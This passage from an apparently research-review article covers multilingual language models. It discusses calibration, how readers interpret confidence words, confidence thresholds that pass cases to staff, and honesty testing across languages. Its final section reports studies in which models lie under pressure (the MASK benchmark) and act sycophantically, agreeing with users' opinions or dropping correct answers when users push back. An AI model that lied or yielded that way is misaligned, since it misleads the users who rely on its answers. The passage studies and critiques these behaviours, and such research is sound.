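Huang and colleagues report that tuning worsened calibration in all languages, but their results include exceptions. When they tuned Mistral 7B on another instruction set, OpenHermes, its ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.071 in English and from 0.025 to 0.067 in French, but fell from 0.060 to 0.043 in Arabic and from 0.070 to 0.042 in Bengali. When they tuned the same model on Alpaca instead, its ECE was 0.33 in Arabic and 0.31 in Bengali. How far overconfidence spreads seems to depend on the training data as well as the language.

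Huang and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy hardly improved also fits GlobalMMLU better than MMLU-ProX. On MMLU-ProX, tuning on OpenHermes raised Gemma 2-2B's average accuracy from 13.7% to 25.3%, so some of its extra confidence was justified. Its expected calibration error still rose, from 0.040 to 0.171. The tuning data may also have included some of the tested languages. Huang and colleagues say that Yoruba was absent, but describe others only as unlikely to appear.

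### Label smoothing

Ordinary tuning sets a target of 100% for the correct next token and 0% for all the others. The training penalty keeps shrinking as the correct token's probability approaches 100%, which pushes the model towards certainty. Label smoothing sets a less extreme target. If there are $K$ choices and $y$ is the correct one, the target for choice $k$ is

$$q_k=(1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]+\frac{\beta}{K}$$

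The term $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the rest, and $\beta$ sets the amount of smoothing. With four choices and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the correct choice and 2.5% for each of the others. The penalty now increases if the model gives the correct choice a probability above 92.5%.

Huang and colleagues smoothed only the tuning data and added no examples in other languages. This cut the average ECE across the 42 languages from 0.071 to 0.032 for Llama tuned on OpenHermes, and from 0.317 to 0.044 for Gemma. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points in either case.

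The benefit of smoothing can therefore carry over to other languages too, which is further evidence of transfer, but it doesn't always. When Mistral was trained on Alpaca, smoothing lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.234 to 0.158 in English but raised it from 0.144 to 0.204 in Amharic.

All these results concern token probabilities. Stated confidence may react differently, since instruction tuning improved its calibration in tests by Terranova and colleagues. They say it improved because stating confidence requires a model to follow instructions and produce structured output. Their overall figures combine seven languages, so they don't show whether the calibration of stated confidence improves as much in Hindi as in English.

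### Shared representations

A model processes text in layers, each producing a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. In the research that Kyriakou and colleagues review, the first and last layers depend more on the language, while the middle layers represent similar meanings in similar ways across languages. Researchers disagree about whether this shared representation is closest to English or neutral between languages.

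If the middle layers also represent how likely an answer is to be right, and training on English biases that representation, the bias would affect every language that uses it. If training changes only the last layers, more of the bias could stay in English.

Kyriakou and colleagues tested part of this idea with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal numbers and predicts whether its answer is right. It combines the layers' representations $h^{(\ell)}$ using weights $\alpha_\ell$ that add up to 1, then calculates a confidence score:

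$$\hat p=\sigma\!\left(v\cdot\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,h^{(\ell)}+b\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers fit $v$, $b$ and the weights on questions in one language, then apply the probe unchanged to other languages. They trained their main probe on French and another on English. The table shows how the English probe performed on a set of factual questions.

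| | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | Qwen3 8B, AUROC | Qwen3 8B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| French | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Spanish | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Polish | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Russian | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The probe could still rank right answers above wrong ones in languages it wasn't trained on, though less well for Llama in Japanese. Its calibration was much less reliable. For Llama in Japanese, the expected calibration error was 0.68, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on Japanese.

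Kyriakou and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to differences in the model's accuracy between languages, but that can't be the whole explanation here. Llama answered 38% of the questions correctly in English and 14% in Japanese, so a probe that kept predicting 38% in Japanese would be off by only 0.24. The actual ECE of 0.68 means the probe's average confidence in Japanese was around 80%.

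The formula shows how ranking can transfer when calibration doesn't. Suppose switching to Japanese adds the same list of numbers, $d$, to the combined representation of every answer. The value inside $\sigma$ then changes by the same amount, $v\cdot d$, for every answer, which raises or lowers all the confidence scores but keeps their order. Languages could therefore share a signal of which answers are right, while the overall level of confidence depends on the language.

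The shared signal seems to lie mostly in the middle layers. Removing small groups of them made the probe worse, while removing later layers sometimes improved it in new languages, probably because those layers carry details specific to the language the probe was trained on.

A bias trained in English may spread further than one trained in another language, such as Japanese, but the evidence is mixed. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for grammatical sentences worked in languages as different as Dutch and Chinese after training on English, but transferred less well after training on other languages. Confidence may not transfer in the same way, since the confidence probes show no consistent advantage for English. On the Japanese questions, the French probe ranked Llama's answers better than the English one did (0.77 against 0.64) and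 Qwen's answers worse (0.64 against 0.78).

Both models had already been post-trained, so the results show that a shared signal exists in chat models, but they don't show that post-training changed it. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it gives a percentage.

### Confidence in the last layers

Zhou and colleagues examined where calibration goes wrong inside the model in languages other than English. At every layer, they applied the step that normally converts only the last layer into token probabilities, and recorded the probability of the model's final answer.

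In English, Llama 3's calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about the 24th of 32 layers onwards. Averaged over all the languages, using the best single layer instead of the last one lowered Llama's ECE from 0.22 to 0.14 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71. Aya's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.18, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.68 to 0.67.

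They suggest that English-centred training shapes the last layer and weakens a confidence signal that works across languages. That would make some of the effect language-specific, since the same training would help calibration in English and harm it elsewhere. But they didn't test matching pairs of base and chat models, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from that of pre-training.

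Part of the pattern may also arise simply because the probability a model gives its final answer starts low in the early layers and generally rises towards the last. If the last layer is overconfident, the probability must have roughly matched the model's accuracy at some earlier layer, and it would reach that level sooner in languages where accuracy is lower.

Llama's results on maths problems fit this well. When confidence was measured as the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, the best layer was the 29th or 30th in the four languages where accuracy was above 50%. It was the 27th or 28th in French, Japanese and Thai, where accuracy was 41% to 45%, and the 23rd in Bengali, where accuracy was 18%.

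Arithmetic of this kind can't explain why Llama's AUROC rose on the multiple-choice questions, because AUROC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence. But the earlier layers' advantage on these questions may partly reflect the answer format. Llama's average confidence in Chinese was 23.2%. If the probabilities of the four options added up to 100%, the largest would always be at least 25%, so the last layer must have given some probability to other tokens. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with two other ways of scoring the answers, which makes format less likely to be the whole explanation.

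### The languages of human preferences

Preference training could spread a bias differently from instruction tuning, because it depends on a reward model. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that differences in rewards explain why Qwen and Llama moved in opposite directions. They describe Qwen's rewards as favoring truthfulness more and Llama's as favoring helpfulness more, which earlier research linked to overconfidence. They propose testing the reward models directly.

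A reward model that learned from English ratings to mark down "I think" might not mark down its Japanese equivalent. That could help explain why GPT-4o hedged so much more in Japanese than in English in the tests by Rathi and colleagues, although a model could also learn to hedge from ordinary Japanese text. Researchers could check whether the penalty differs between languages by giving a reward model the same answer with and without a phrase of doubt in each language and comparing the drop in score.

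The languages used in post-training may matter too. Aya, whose developers prioritized covering many languages, was overconfident in both English and other languages, while Llama 3 was underconfident only outside English. This fits the idea that English-centred training affects languages unevenly, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Testing base and chat models in each language

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence for transfer because they changed a model's training and measured the result in many languages. The evidence from probes and layers is less direct because the researchers didn't vary the models' training. Mistral changed in opposite directions in French and Arabic, which is the clearest sign that the same training can also affect languages differently. None of this evidence shows whether a bias in probability judgments, as opposed to confidence in answers,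 carries over from one language to another.

Running OptimismBench's base and chat comparison in each language would address that directly. The change in language $L$, and the share of the English change that reaches it, would be

$$\Delta_L=\mathrm{Skew}_{\text{chat},L}-\mathrm{Skew}_{\text{base},L}\qquad\qquad T_L=\frac{\Delta_L}{\Delta_{\text{English}}}$$

$T_L$ is 1 for full transfer and 0 for no transfer. Suppose a base model has a Skew of −3 in English and +4 in Korean, and its chat version has +12 in English and +10 in Korean. The chat model has similar scores in the two languages, but post-training added 15 points in English and only 6 in Korean, so $T_L$ is 6/15, or 0.4. The other 4 points of the Korean score were already in the base model.

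The existing 60 scenarios could detect only large differences. Each Skew score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. Comparing the changes in two languages involves four scores, which doubles the margin to 4 to 6 points if the errors are independent. That margin is small enough to study Llama's changes of 15 to 41 points, but not Qwen2.5-7B's change of 5.6.

Researchers would also need to show base models a few worked examples in each language so that more of their replies are readable, and to report the average answers about success and failure separately.

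Researchers could test whether English has a special role by tuning one copy of a base model on English instructions and another on the same instructions translated into Korean. If the English-tuned copy's Korean answers changed more than the Korean-tuned copy's English answers, training in English would transfer more strongly. Equal effects in both directions would suggest representations that neither language dominates.

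## What uneven confidence does to users around the world

Chat models usually express confidence to users in words such as "probably" or "certainly", not percentages. A model's choice of words may vary by language, as when GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese. Readers may also interpret similar words differently. If they do, even a model that was equally confident in every language would mislead some of them.

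### How readers interpret words of confidence

Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to rate answers to exam questions that GPT-5 mini had written at four levels of certainty. Between seven and ten speakers of each language rated 80 answers. On average, they put the model's confidence between 47% and 69% in Italian, 39% and 61% in English, and 34% and 60% in Japanese.

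Speakers of different languages differed most over the extreme phrases. Language accounted for about 39% of the variation in ratings of the most doubtful phrases and 36% for the most certain ones, but only 14% for moderate ones. Italian and Hindi speakers read the most confidence into the most doubtful phrases, but at the next level of certainty, English and German speakers gave higher probabilities.

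Some of these differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases in each language, and if its most doubtful Italian phrases were milder than its most doubtful German ones, Italians would rate them higher even if both groups read words the same way. The researchers also dropped raters who put a very certain phrase below 40% or a very doubtful one above 60%. That rule catches careless raters, but it also excludes people who do read the phrases that way. It removed three of the ten Hindi raters and two of the ten Chinese raters.

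Climate reports offer a cleaner test because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns an official probability range to phrases such as "likely". *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested these phrases on 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The size of the error can still vary. In *Lost in translation?*, British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the official meanings, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and were less consistent with one another.

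Language models may not share this difference. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) found only minor differences between the probabilities that models assigned to words like "likely" in English and in Chinese. Chinese readers could therefore misunderstand a model more often if it uses the Chinese word for "likely" to express the same probability as the English word, though newer models may behave differently.

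Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC print a range of numbers beside each probability phrase, partly to help readers across cultures and languages. "Likely" would mean 60% to 85% by default, and authors could narrow it to, say, 65% to 75% where the evidence allowed. A chat model could do the same, but its numbers would have to be well calibrated. In Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, stated percentages were the worst calibrated kind of confidence.

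### When people rely on a confident answer

In their bilingual experiment, Rathi and colleagues measured what people do when they read such words. The experiment included 45 people each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw the openings of 30 replies in English and 30 in the other language, and chose each time whether to rely on the model or look the answer up.

The researchers then estimated how often a person would rely on a wrong answer that contained a strengthener. They multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that people relied on by the share of such answers that GPT-4o got wrong in a separate test.

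| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on the reply | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| The answer was wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Both | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

Japanese readers' risk is 1.57 times that of English readers. Their greater reliance multiplies the risk by 1.19 and the model's more frequent errors multiply it by 1.32, so the errors contribute more to the difference. French and German readers relied on strong wording less than English readers did, but their risk was still higher because more of the answers were wrong.

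The 11.72% applies only to answers with a strengthener, which are rarer in Japanese. The risk over all answers is a sum over every kind of wording $k$, including doubtful, moderate and plain replies:

$$P(\text{relies on a wrong answer})=\sum_k P(k)\;P(\text{wrong}\mid k)\;P(\text{relies}\mid k)$$

Rathi and colleagues' figure is the product of the last two terms for strong wording. Strengtheners made up 42% of GPT-4o's English expressions of confidence, so strong wording contributes 0.42 × 7.47%, or about 3.1%, to the English total. It would contribute the same in Japanese if strengtheners made up 27% of the Japanese expressions. Weakeners made up 59% of them, so strengtheners made up at most 41%, and the Japanese contribution could be higher or lower than the English one.

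Hedging protects Japanese readers less in Japanese than in English, because the Japanese bilinguals relied more on the Japanese replies whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong. Replies that express no level of confidence may be a bigger problem in every language, because models rarely express confidence unless asked, and people rely on such replies even more than on strongly worded ones.

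The risk figures are also rough. The error rates come from exam questions, while the reliance rates come from trivia that the researchers chose because few people would know the answers. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. Participants had to do so in the experiment because it hid the answers, but a user who sees a full reply can sometimes spot a mistake. The English reliance rate is an average over all three groups of bilinguals, so the table compares groups that only partly overlap.

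### Advice that changes with the language

Language can also affect what a model recommends. In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for advice on choosing a university, moving to another city and planning a short trip. They wrote the requests in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and German. Each request named three options, such as Harvard, Kyoto and Tsinghua, which the model discussed and scored out of 10. In the example behind the title, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points in English and 10 in Chinese.

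To measure this local preference, the researchers took the average score for a country's universities in that country's language and subtracted the average across all six languages. These are GPT-4's results for universities.

| | US | UK | China | Japan | France | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
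| Without it | −0.22 | −0.24 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Half a point is enough to reverse the order of two universities with similar scores. Reasoning step by step didn't reliably help. It reduced GPT-4's preference for Japanese universities but increased its preference for French, German and South Korean ones, and in GPT-3.5 it raised the Chinese figure from 0.19 to 0.68. Details that should hardly matter had effects of a similar size. GPT-4's South Korean figure rose from 0.33 to about 0.74 when the prompt gave the applicant's sex, whether male or female.

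A local preference can be reasonable. Someone who writes in Korean probably lives in South Korea, where a local university may be cheaper and require no visa. The prompts did not give the student's home country, so the model may have inferred it from the language. Liu and colleagues could separate this inference from bias by naming the same home country in every language. Asking for the student's chance of admission, instead of a score, would also let researchers check the answer against the facts. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

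### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Many organisations let a model act when its confidence is high and pass the other cases to staff, without showing users the model's confidence. Coverage is the share of cases the model handles itself. If a model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, it can keep its error rate low by answering only the questions where its confidence is highest.

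Grimbly used this to estimate the effect of the gap between English and 16 African languages. The measure, coverage at English-level risk, is the largest share of questions a model can answer in another language without exceeding its English error rate. The model answers every question in English, so its English coverage is 100% by definition. Coverage in the African languages averaged 7.6%, as mentioned earlier. Swahili was highest at about 20%, and most of the languages were below 10%.

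Low accuracy would limit coverage even if confidence ranked the answers perfectly. At the models' average accuracy of 35% in the African languages, a perfect ranking of 100 questions would put the 35 right answers first. A model could then add 16 wrong ones before its accuracy fell to the English level of 69%, since 35 out of 51 is 69%. In general, with accuracies $a_{\text{African}}$ and $a_{\text{English}}$,

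$$\text{best possible coverage}=\frac{a_{\text{African}}}{a_{\text{English}}}$$

Grimbly calculated this for each model and got an average of 50.8%. Lower accuracy therefore removes about half the coverage, and imperfect ranking removes most of the rest.

The measure has two drawbacks for anyone choosing a model. Grimbly picked each threshold after seeing which answers were right, so a real system would probably do worse. The measure also holds each model to a standard based on its own performance in English. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-9B were about equally accurate in the African languages (39% and 38%) and ranked their answers equally well, but their coverage was 7% and 13%. Qwen's was lower because it is better in English, so its error limit was 18% of the questions it answered, compared with 31% for Gemma.

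Correcting the confidence scores doesn't raise this coverage. Grimbly used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to a sample of answers in each language and replaces each confidence $p$ with

$$p'=\sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),\qquad a>0$$

where $\sigma$ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Scaling cut the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 on answers that Grimbly had held back. But because $a$ is positive, the scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so coverage stayed at 7.5% on the held-back answers.

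The correction is still useful. Before it, a clinic that accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence would have accepted many wrong ones. Afterwards, the same rule would send most African-language questions to staff, which is safer but leaves them with most of the work.

Medical questions show a similar contrast. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model got 43.9% of the English questions wrong, but only 9.8% of the fifth it was most confident about. In Arabic, it got 57.0% wrong overall and 35.4% wrong in the most confident fifth. The English and Arabic questions came from different tests, which may explain part of the difference.

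### One threshold in two languages

Organisations often set a single confidence threshold for all their users. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on three commercial services that sort requests into categories and return a probability for each category. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna put the request "hey siri what's the time" in the right category with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. With a threshold of 0.9, the English speaker gets an immediate answer and the other two wait for a person, although the model was right in all three languages.

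The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages. These are gpt-6-luna's approximate results in two of them.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Handled automatically | 590 | 360 |
| Handled automatically but wrong | 30 | 21 |
| Passed to a person | 410 | 640 |
| Passed to a person although the model was right | 220 | 320 |

Swahili speakers would get slightly fewer wrong automatic answers than English speakers, but many more would have to wait. When gpt-6-luna used the same threshold on another task, judging whether one sentence followed from another, 29% of the answers it handled automatically in Urdu were wrong. A common threshold can therefore delay answers for some users and give others wrong ones, depending on whether the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

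Lower accuracy explains only part of the difference in coverage. When Yao and colleagues adjusted the results as if 75% of answers were right in every language, coverage in English was still 7 to 9 points above the average for the other languages. On requests that a service got right in both languages, it handled the English version automatically an average of 8.6 to 11.7 points more often.

Checking calibration alone could miss this. For gpt-6-luna, expected calibration error in every language was within 1.8 points of the English figure, but coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English. If a model is less accurate in Javanese than in English and its confidence is lower to match, it is well calibrated in both languages but still sends more Javanese speakers to the queue.

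The harm the queue does depends on things these tests did not measure. Yao and colleagues had no data on staff numbers, waiting times or what happened to the people who waited, and Grimbly did not study a system in use. A short wait for a colleague who speaks Javanese is a minor inconvenience, but a clinic or public office may have nobody who does, and the benchmarks don't measure how often that happens.

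### What the remedies fix

Setting a separate threshold for each language can keep errors near a target on average, but it doesn't equalise coverage. When Yao and colleagues chose each language's threshold to keep errors at about 5%, coverage in English was still 17 to 19 percentage points above the average for the other languages. In a smaller test with gpt-6-luna, errors exceeded 5% in 17 of 51 languages with separate thresholds and in 12 with a single threshold set on English. With the English threshold, errors reached 11% in Albanian.

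Separate thresholds also need people to label requests in every language, and small samples are unreliable. The researchers split the 150 requests per language in half at random 200 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. It missed the 5% target 47% of the time. To be 90% sure that the true error rate is at most 5%, an organisation needs at least 45 automatically handled requests without a single mistake, because

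$$0.95^{45}\approx 0.099$$

which is just under 10%. If a model handles only 27% of requests, as gpt-6-luna did in Javanese, finding 45 takes about 170 labelled requests, and more if any of them is wrong. Yao and colleagues' procedure tests a series of thresholds and so needs more still. With 500 labels per language, it could guarantee the target in 87% of trials for Microsoft's service and 78% for Perplexity's, but only 18% for gpt-6-luna.

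Translated examples may make poor calibration cheaper to correct. Yang et al. (2026), in *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, found that adding a small set of cheaply translated questions to the fine-tuning or calibration data improved calibration in languages other than English. But Grimbly's results show that better calibration alone doesn't improve ranking.

Translating each request into English before the model sees it improves coverage more. The table shows the English advantage that Yao and colleagues measured, in percentage points, first for requests that the service got right in both languages and then for all requests.

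| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.9, original language | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Threshold of 0.9, translated | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Errors held to 5%, original language | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Errors held to 5%, translated | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

With a threshold of 0.9, translation almost removed the gap. It raised gpt-6-luna's coverage from 36% to 58% in Swahili and from 27% to 57% in Javanese. The gap shrank less when errors had to stay at 5%, and for gpt-6-luna the change could be due to chance. One likely reason is that translation makes the model more confident about some requests it still gets wrong. gpt-6-luna's error rate on the Swahili requests it handled rose from 5.8% to 7.1%.

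The test's requests were originally in English, so a translator could have restored the original wording, and the test might have overstated the benefit of translation. About 18% of the translations matched the original, but the improvement remained without them. The researchers also tried requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages. The services handled human translations of these into English 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the originals, again counting only requests they got right in both languages.

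Translating the instructions into the user's language widened gpt-6-luna's gap from 8.3 to 18.1 points and made no clear difference to the other two services.

Whether English text helps also depends on the model and the task. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) gave two small models questions in the original language, in English translation, or in both together. These are the results for Urdu and Yoruba, with accuracy in per cent and ECE in percentage points.

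| | Original: accuracy / ECE | English: accuracy / ECE | Both: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 / 12.4 | 44.3 / 12.8 | 44.3 / 14.1 |
| Reading, Qwen3-4B | 46.0 / 9.4 | 85.4 / 6.5 | 81.7 / 9.3 |
| Exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5 / 10.0 | 29.4 / 13.1 | 33.7 / 13.5 |
| Exam questions, Qwen3-4B | 28.6 / 12.8 | 35.9 / 18.2 | 44.6 / 17.6 |

On the reading test, translation nearly doubled Qwen's accuracy and improved its calibration. On the exam questions, English made both models more accurate but worse calibrated, so an organisation that adds translation should recheck its thresholds. Llama's reading result is puzzling. The passages are the same in every language, so good translations from Urdu and Yoruba should have brought its accuracy close to the 82% it reached on passages translated from high-resource languages.

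In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) left questions in their original language but told the model to reason in English. Across 22 languages, this closed the gap between low- and high-resource languages in how well nine measures of uncertainty worked. They conclude that models mostly understand low-resource languages and that the problem arises when models write in them.

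That can't fully explain the results for the models Grimbly tested. They answered with a single letter and wrote no reasoning in an African language, but their confidence still ranked answers poorly, and translating the questions helped. Reading questions in these languages therefore seems to be part of the problem for smaller models. Alfarano and colleagues also found that the best measure of confidence depends on model size: token probabilities worked best in smaller models and stated confidence in larger ones. The result for larger models is convenient for organisations that use large commercial models, which often don't reveal their token probabilities. But a user who can't read English couldn't check reasoning written in it.

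Organisations that run their own models can also estimate confidence from the model's internal states, using probes like those Kyriakou and colleagues trained or the earlier layers Zhou and colleagues used. Unlike Platt scaling, these methods can change how answers rank by confidence, so they could raise coverage at a fixed error rate if the new ranking is better in the language concerned.

The remaining option is to choose another model, but the one with the smallest gap between languages isn't necessarily the best. Yao and colleagues tested an older classifier that its developer had trained on examples in all 51 languages. Its gap was only 1.8 points, but in its worst language it got 13.9% of the requests it handled wrong, compared with at most 8.2% for the commercial services. In the medical tests, Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, had a smaller gap between the two languages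 than Qwen but was less accurate in both. Among the fifth of its Arabic answers with the highest confidence, 54.3% were wrong.

When errors had to stay at about 5%, Perplexity's service had the largest English advantage of the three services, and gpt-6-luna had the smallest. But Perplexity's service handled 68% of requests in the average non-English language, which is more than gpt-6-luna handled in either English (58%) or the average non-English language (41%). A Swahili or Tamil speaker would care more about coverage in their own language than about its gap with English.

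## Testing a model's honesty in many languages

Suppose a model answers Canberra when asked in English for the capital of Australia, but Sydney when asked in Swahili. The second answer is false but not necessarily dishonest. The model may have learned the fact from English text and failed to recall it in Swahili, or it may have misread the question. The answer would be dishonest if the model treated Canberra as correct in Swahili too but said Sydney anyway, perhaps because the user seemed to want that answer.

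A test can measure whether an answer is true, whether the model says what it believes, or whether it admits doubt. A model with weak Swahili might give many false answers and still be honest if it reports its best guess and says it is unsure.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when it isn't pressured to say something else, which avoids the question of whether models believe things as people do. The researchers first put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a misleading press statement, and then ask it about the same fact three times without pressure. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an error.

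In English, models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among ten well-known models from 2025 or earlier, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. A test that only counts correct answers in Swahili therefore can't measure how honest a model is in Swahili.

### Sycophancy in other languages

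Most of the multilingual research concerns sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated view despite evidence against it. The largest comparison, *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tested six open models in 38 languages. Each prompt expressed an opinion on one of 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. Rather than having the models write replies, the researchers supplied one that agreed and one that refused or disagreed, and recorded which had the higher probability per token under the model. These are the shares of prompts for which the agreeing reply was more probable. The unsupported languages are five that hardly appear in instruction training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

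| | High-resource | Low-resource | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models agreed more in the unsupported languages than in the high-resource ones. The gap was 29.2 points for Mistral and 36.4 for Sarvam-M, whose developers focused on Indian languages. Sarvam-M and Gemma, however, had almost no gap between high- and low-resource languages.

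However, a model that can't read the prompt and picks a reply at random will agree half the time, and most of the rates in the last column are close to 50%. Suppose a model understands a share $k$ of the prompts, agrees with a share $s$ of those, and guesses on the rest. Its agreement rate is

$$r=k\,s+(1-k)\times 50\%$$

This formula gives Llama's rate of 35.2% if Llama is as sycophantic as in high-resource languages (24.1%) but understands only 57% of the prompts and guesses on the rest. Guessing can't explain rates above 50%, and several models agreed with more than 70% of prompts on the most dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But a model might prefer the agreeing reply because its wording is more common. Showing the same two replies after a prompt with the opposite opinion, or with none, would reveal such a preference.

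The gap was about as large on neutral topics as on safety-critical ones. For Qwen, it was 18.2 and 19.8 points, respectively. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection where it matters most, but the same pattern would appear if the models couldn't tell what the topic was. On neutral topics such as entertainment, models also have little evidence to contradict, so agreement there isn't sycophancy in the strict sense.

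The researchers also found that general-purpose models agreed more in languages whose words the models split into more tokens. They describe this as causal evidence, but it is a correlation, and those languages also have less training text. The score is an average over tokens, so the splitting could affect the measurement as well as the model.

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) let models write their own replies. They took 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism, attributed each to a friend of the user, and asked for the model's stance in six languages. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the opinions in Arabic, 18% in English and 10% in Portuguese. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 43% in French and 2% in Portuguese.

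They then counted the opinions that a model agreed with in exactly one language. There were 35 for Claude 3.5 Haiku (10%), 109 for Gemini (31%) and 118 for GPT-4o mini (33%). These totals are hard to interpret, because chance alone can produce high ones. If a model agreed with each opinion at random 10% of the time in every language, the share it agreed with in exactly one of six would be

$$6\times 0.1\times 0.9^5\approx 35\%$$

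Aldahlawi and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how often a model changes its stance within one language. But chance should spread the cases evenly across the languages, and 74 of GPT-4o mini's 118 cases were in Arabic, compared with about 20 under an even spread.

Language clearly affected agreement, but the effect may not be sycophancy. In Arabic, the cases mostly involved opposition to feminism and abortion. A model that had absorbed more conservative views from Arabic text would agree with those opinions whoever held them. Some agreement was also harmless, as when Claude agreed in English that men and women should have equal rights. Pairing each opinion with its opposite would help distinguish sycophancy from conservatism, since a sycophantic model would agree with both opinions and a conservative model with only one.

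Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, used questions with correct answers, so they could check what a model knew before anyone challenged it. Three models answered 100 multiple-choice questions from each of two tests in six languages. The user then pushed back in one of four ways, for example by saying that most people disagreed, but never proposed a different answer. This table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer on questions about common misconceptions.

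| | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3% | 45.7% | 46.5% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.3% | 30.0% | 45.9% | 39.3% | 21.8% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.6% | 18.8% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 20.5% | 23.0% |

Qwen yielded to pressure most often in English, where it answered best, and least often in Japanese, where it answered worst. Llama yielded about half the time in every language. Weaker knowledge of a language therefore doesn't always make a model more likely to yield.

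Pokharel and Agrawal's results undercut the interpretation that more agreement means more sycophancy. On the misconception questions, Llama changed a right answer in 23% of trials and a wrong one in 41%. Across the three models, 40% to 45% of the changes from a wrong answer led to the right one. In Khmer, where models have less knowledge, much of the apparent sycophancy could be uncertainty of this kind. The results do not refute the pattern that Shah and colleagues found, because Pokharel and Agrawal tested no low-resource languages, and changing an answer to a factual question is different from preferring a reply that endorses an opinion.

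Pokharel and Agrawal's method doesn't fully separate knowledge from luck either. Llama got 44% of the general-knowledge questions right in Japanese. If it guessed at random among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, about 19 of every 44 correct answers were lucky, and giving up a lucky guess isn't sycophancy. The design also lacks a neutral follow-up, such as a request to answer again, to show how often answers change without pressure.

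The pressure on a model may also be stronger in one language than in another. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* reports that some models deferred more to a scholarly tone than to a claim of expertise, and that sycophancy differed between regional variants of Spanish and of Portuguese. A translator who makes a challenge slightly more formal could therefore change the result.

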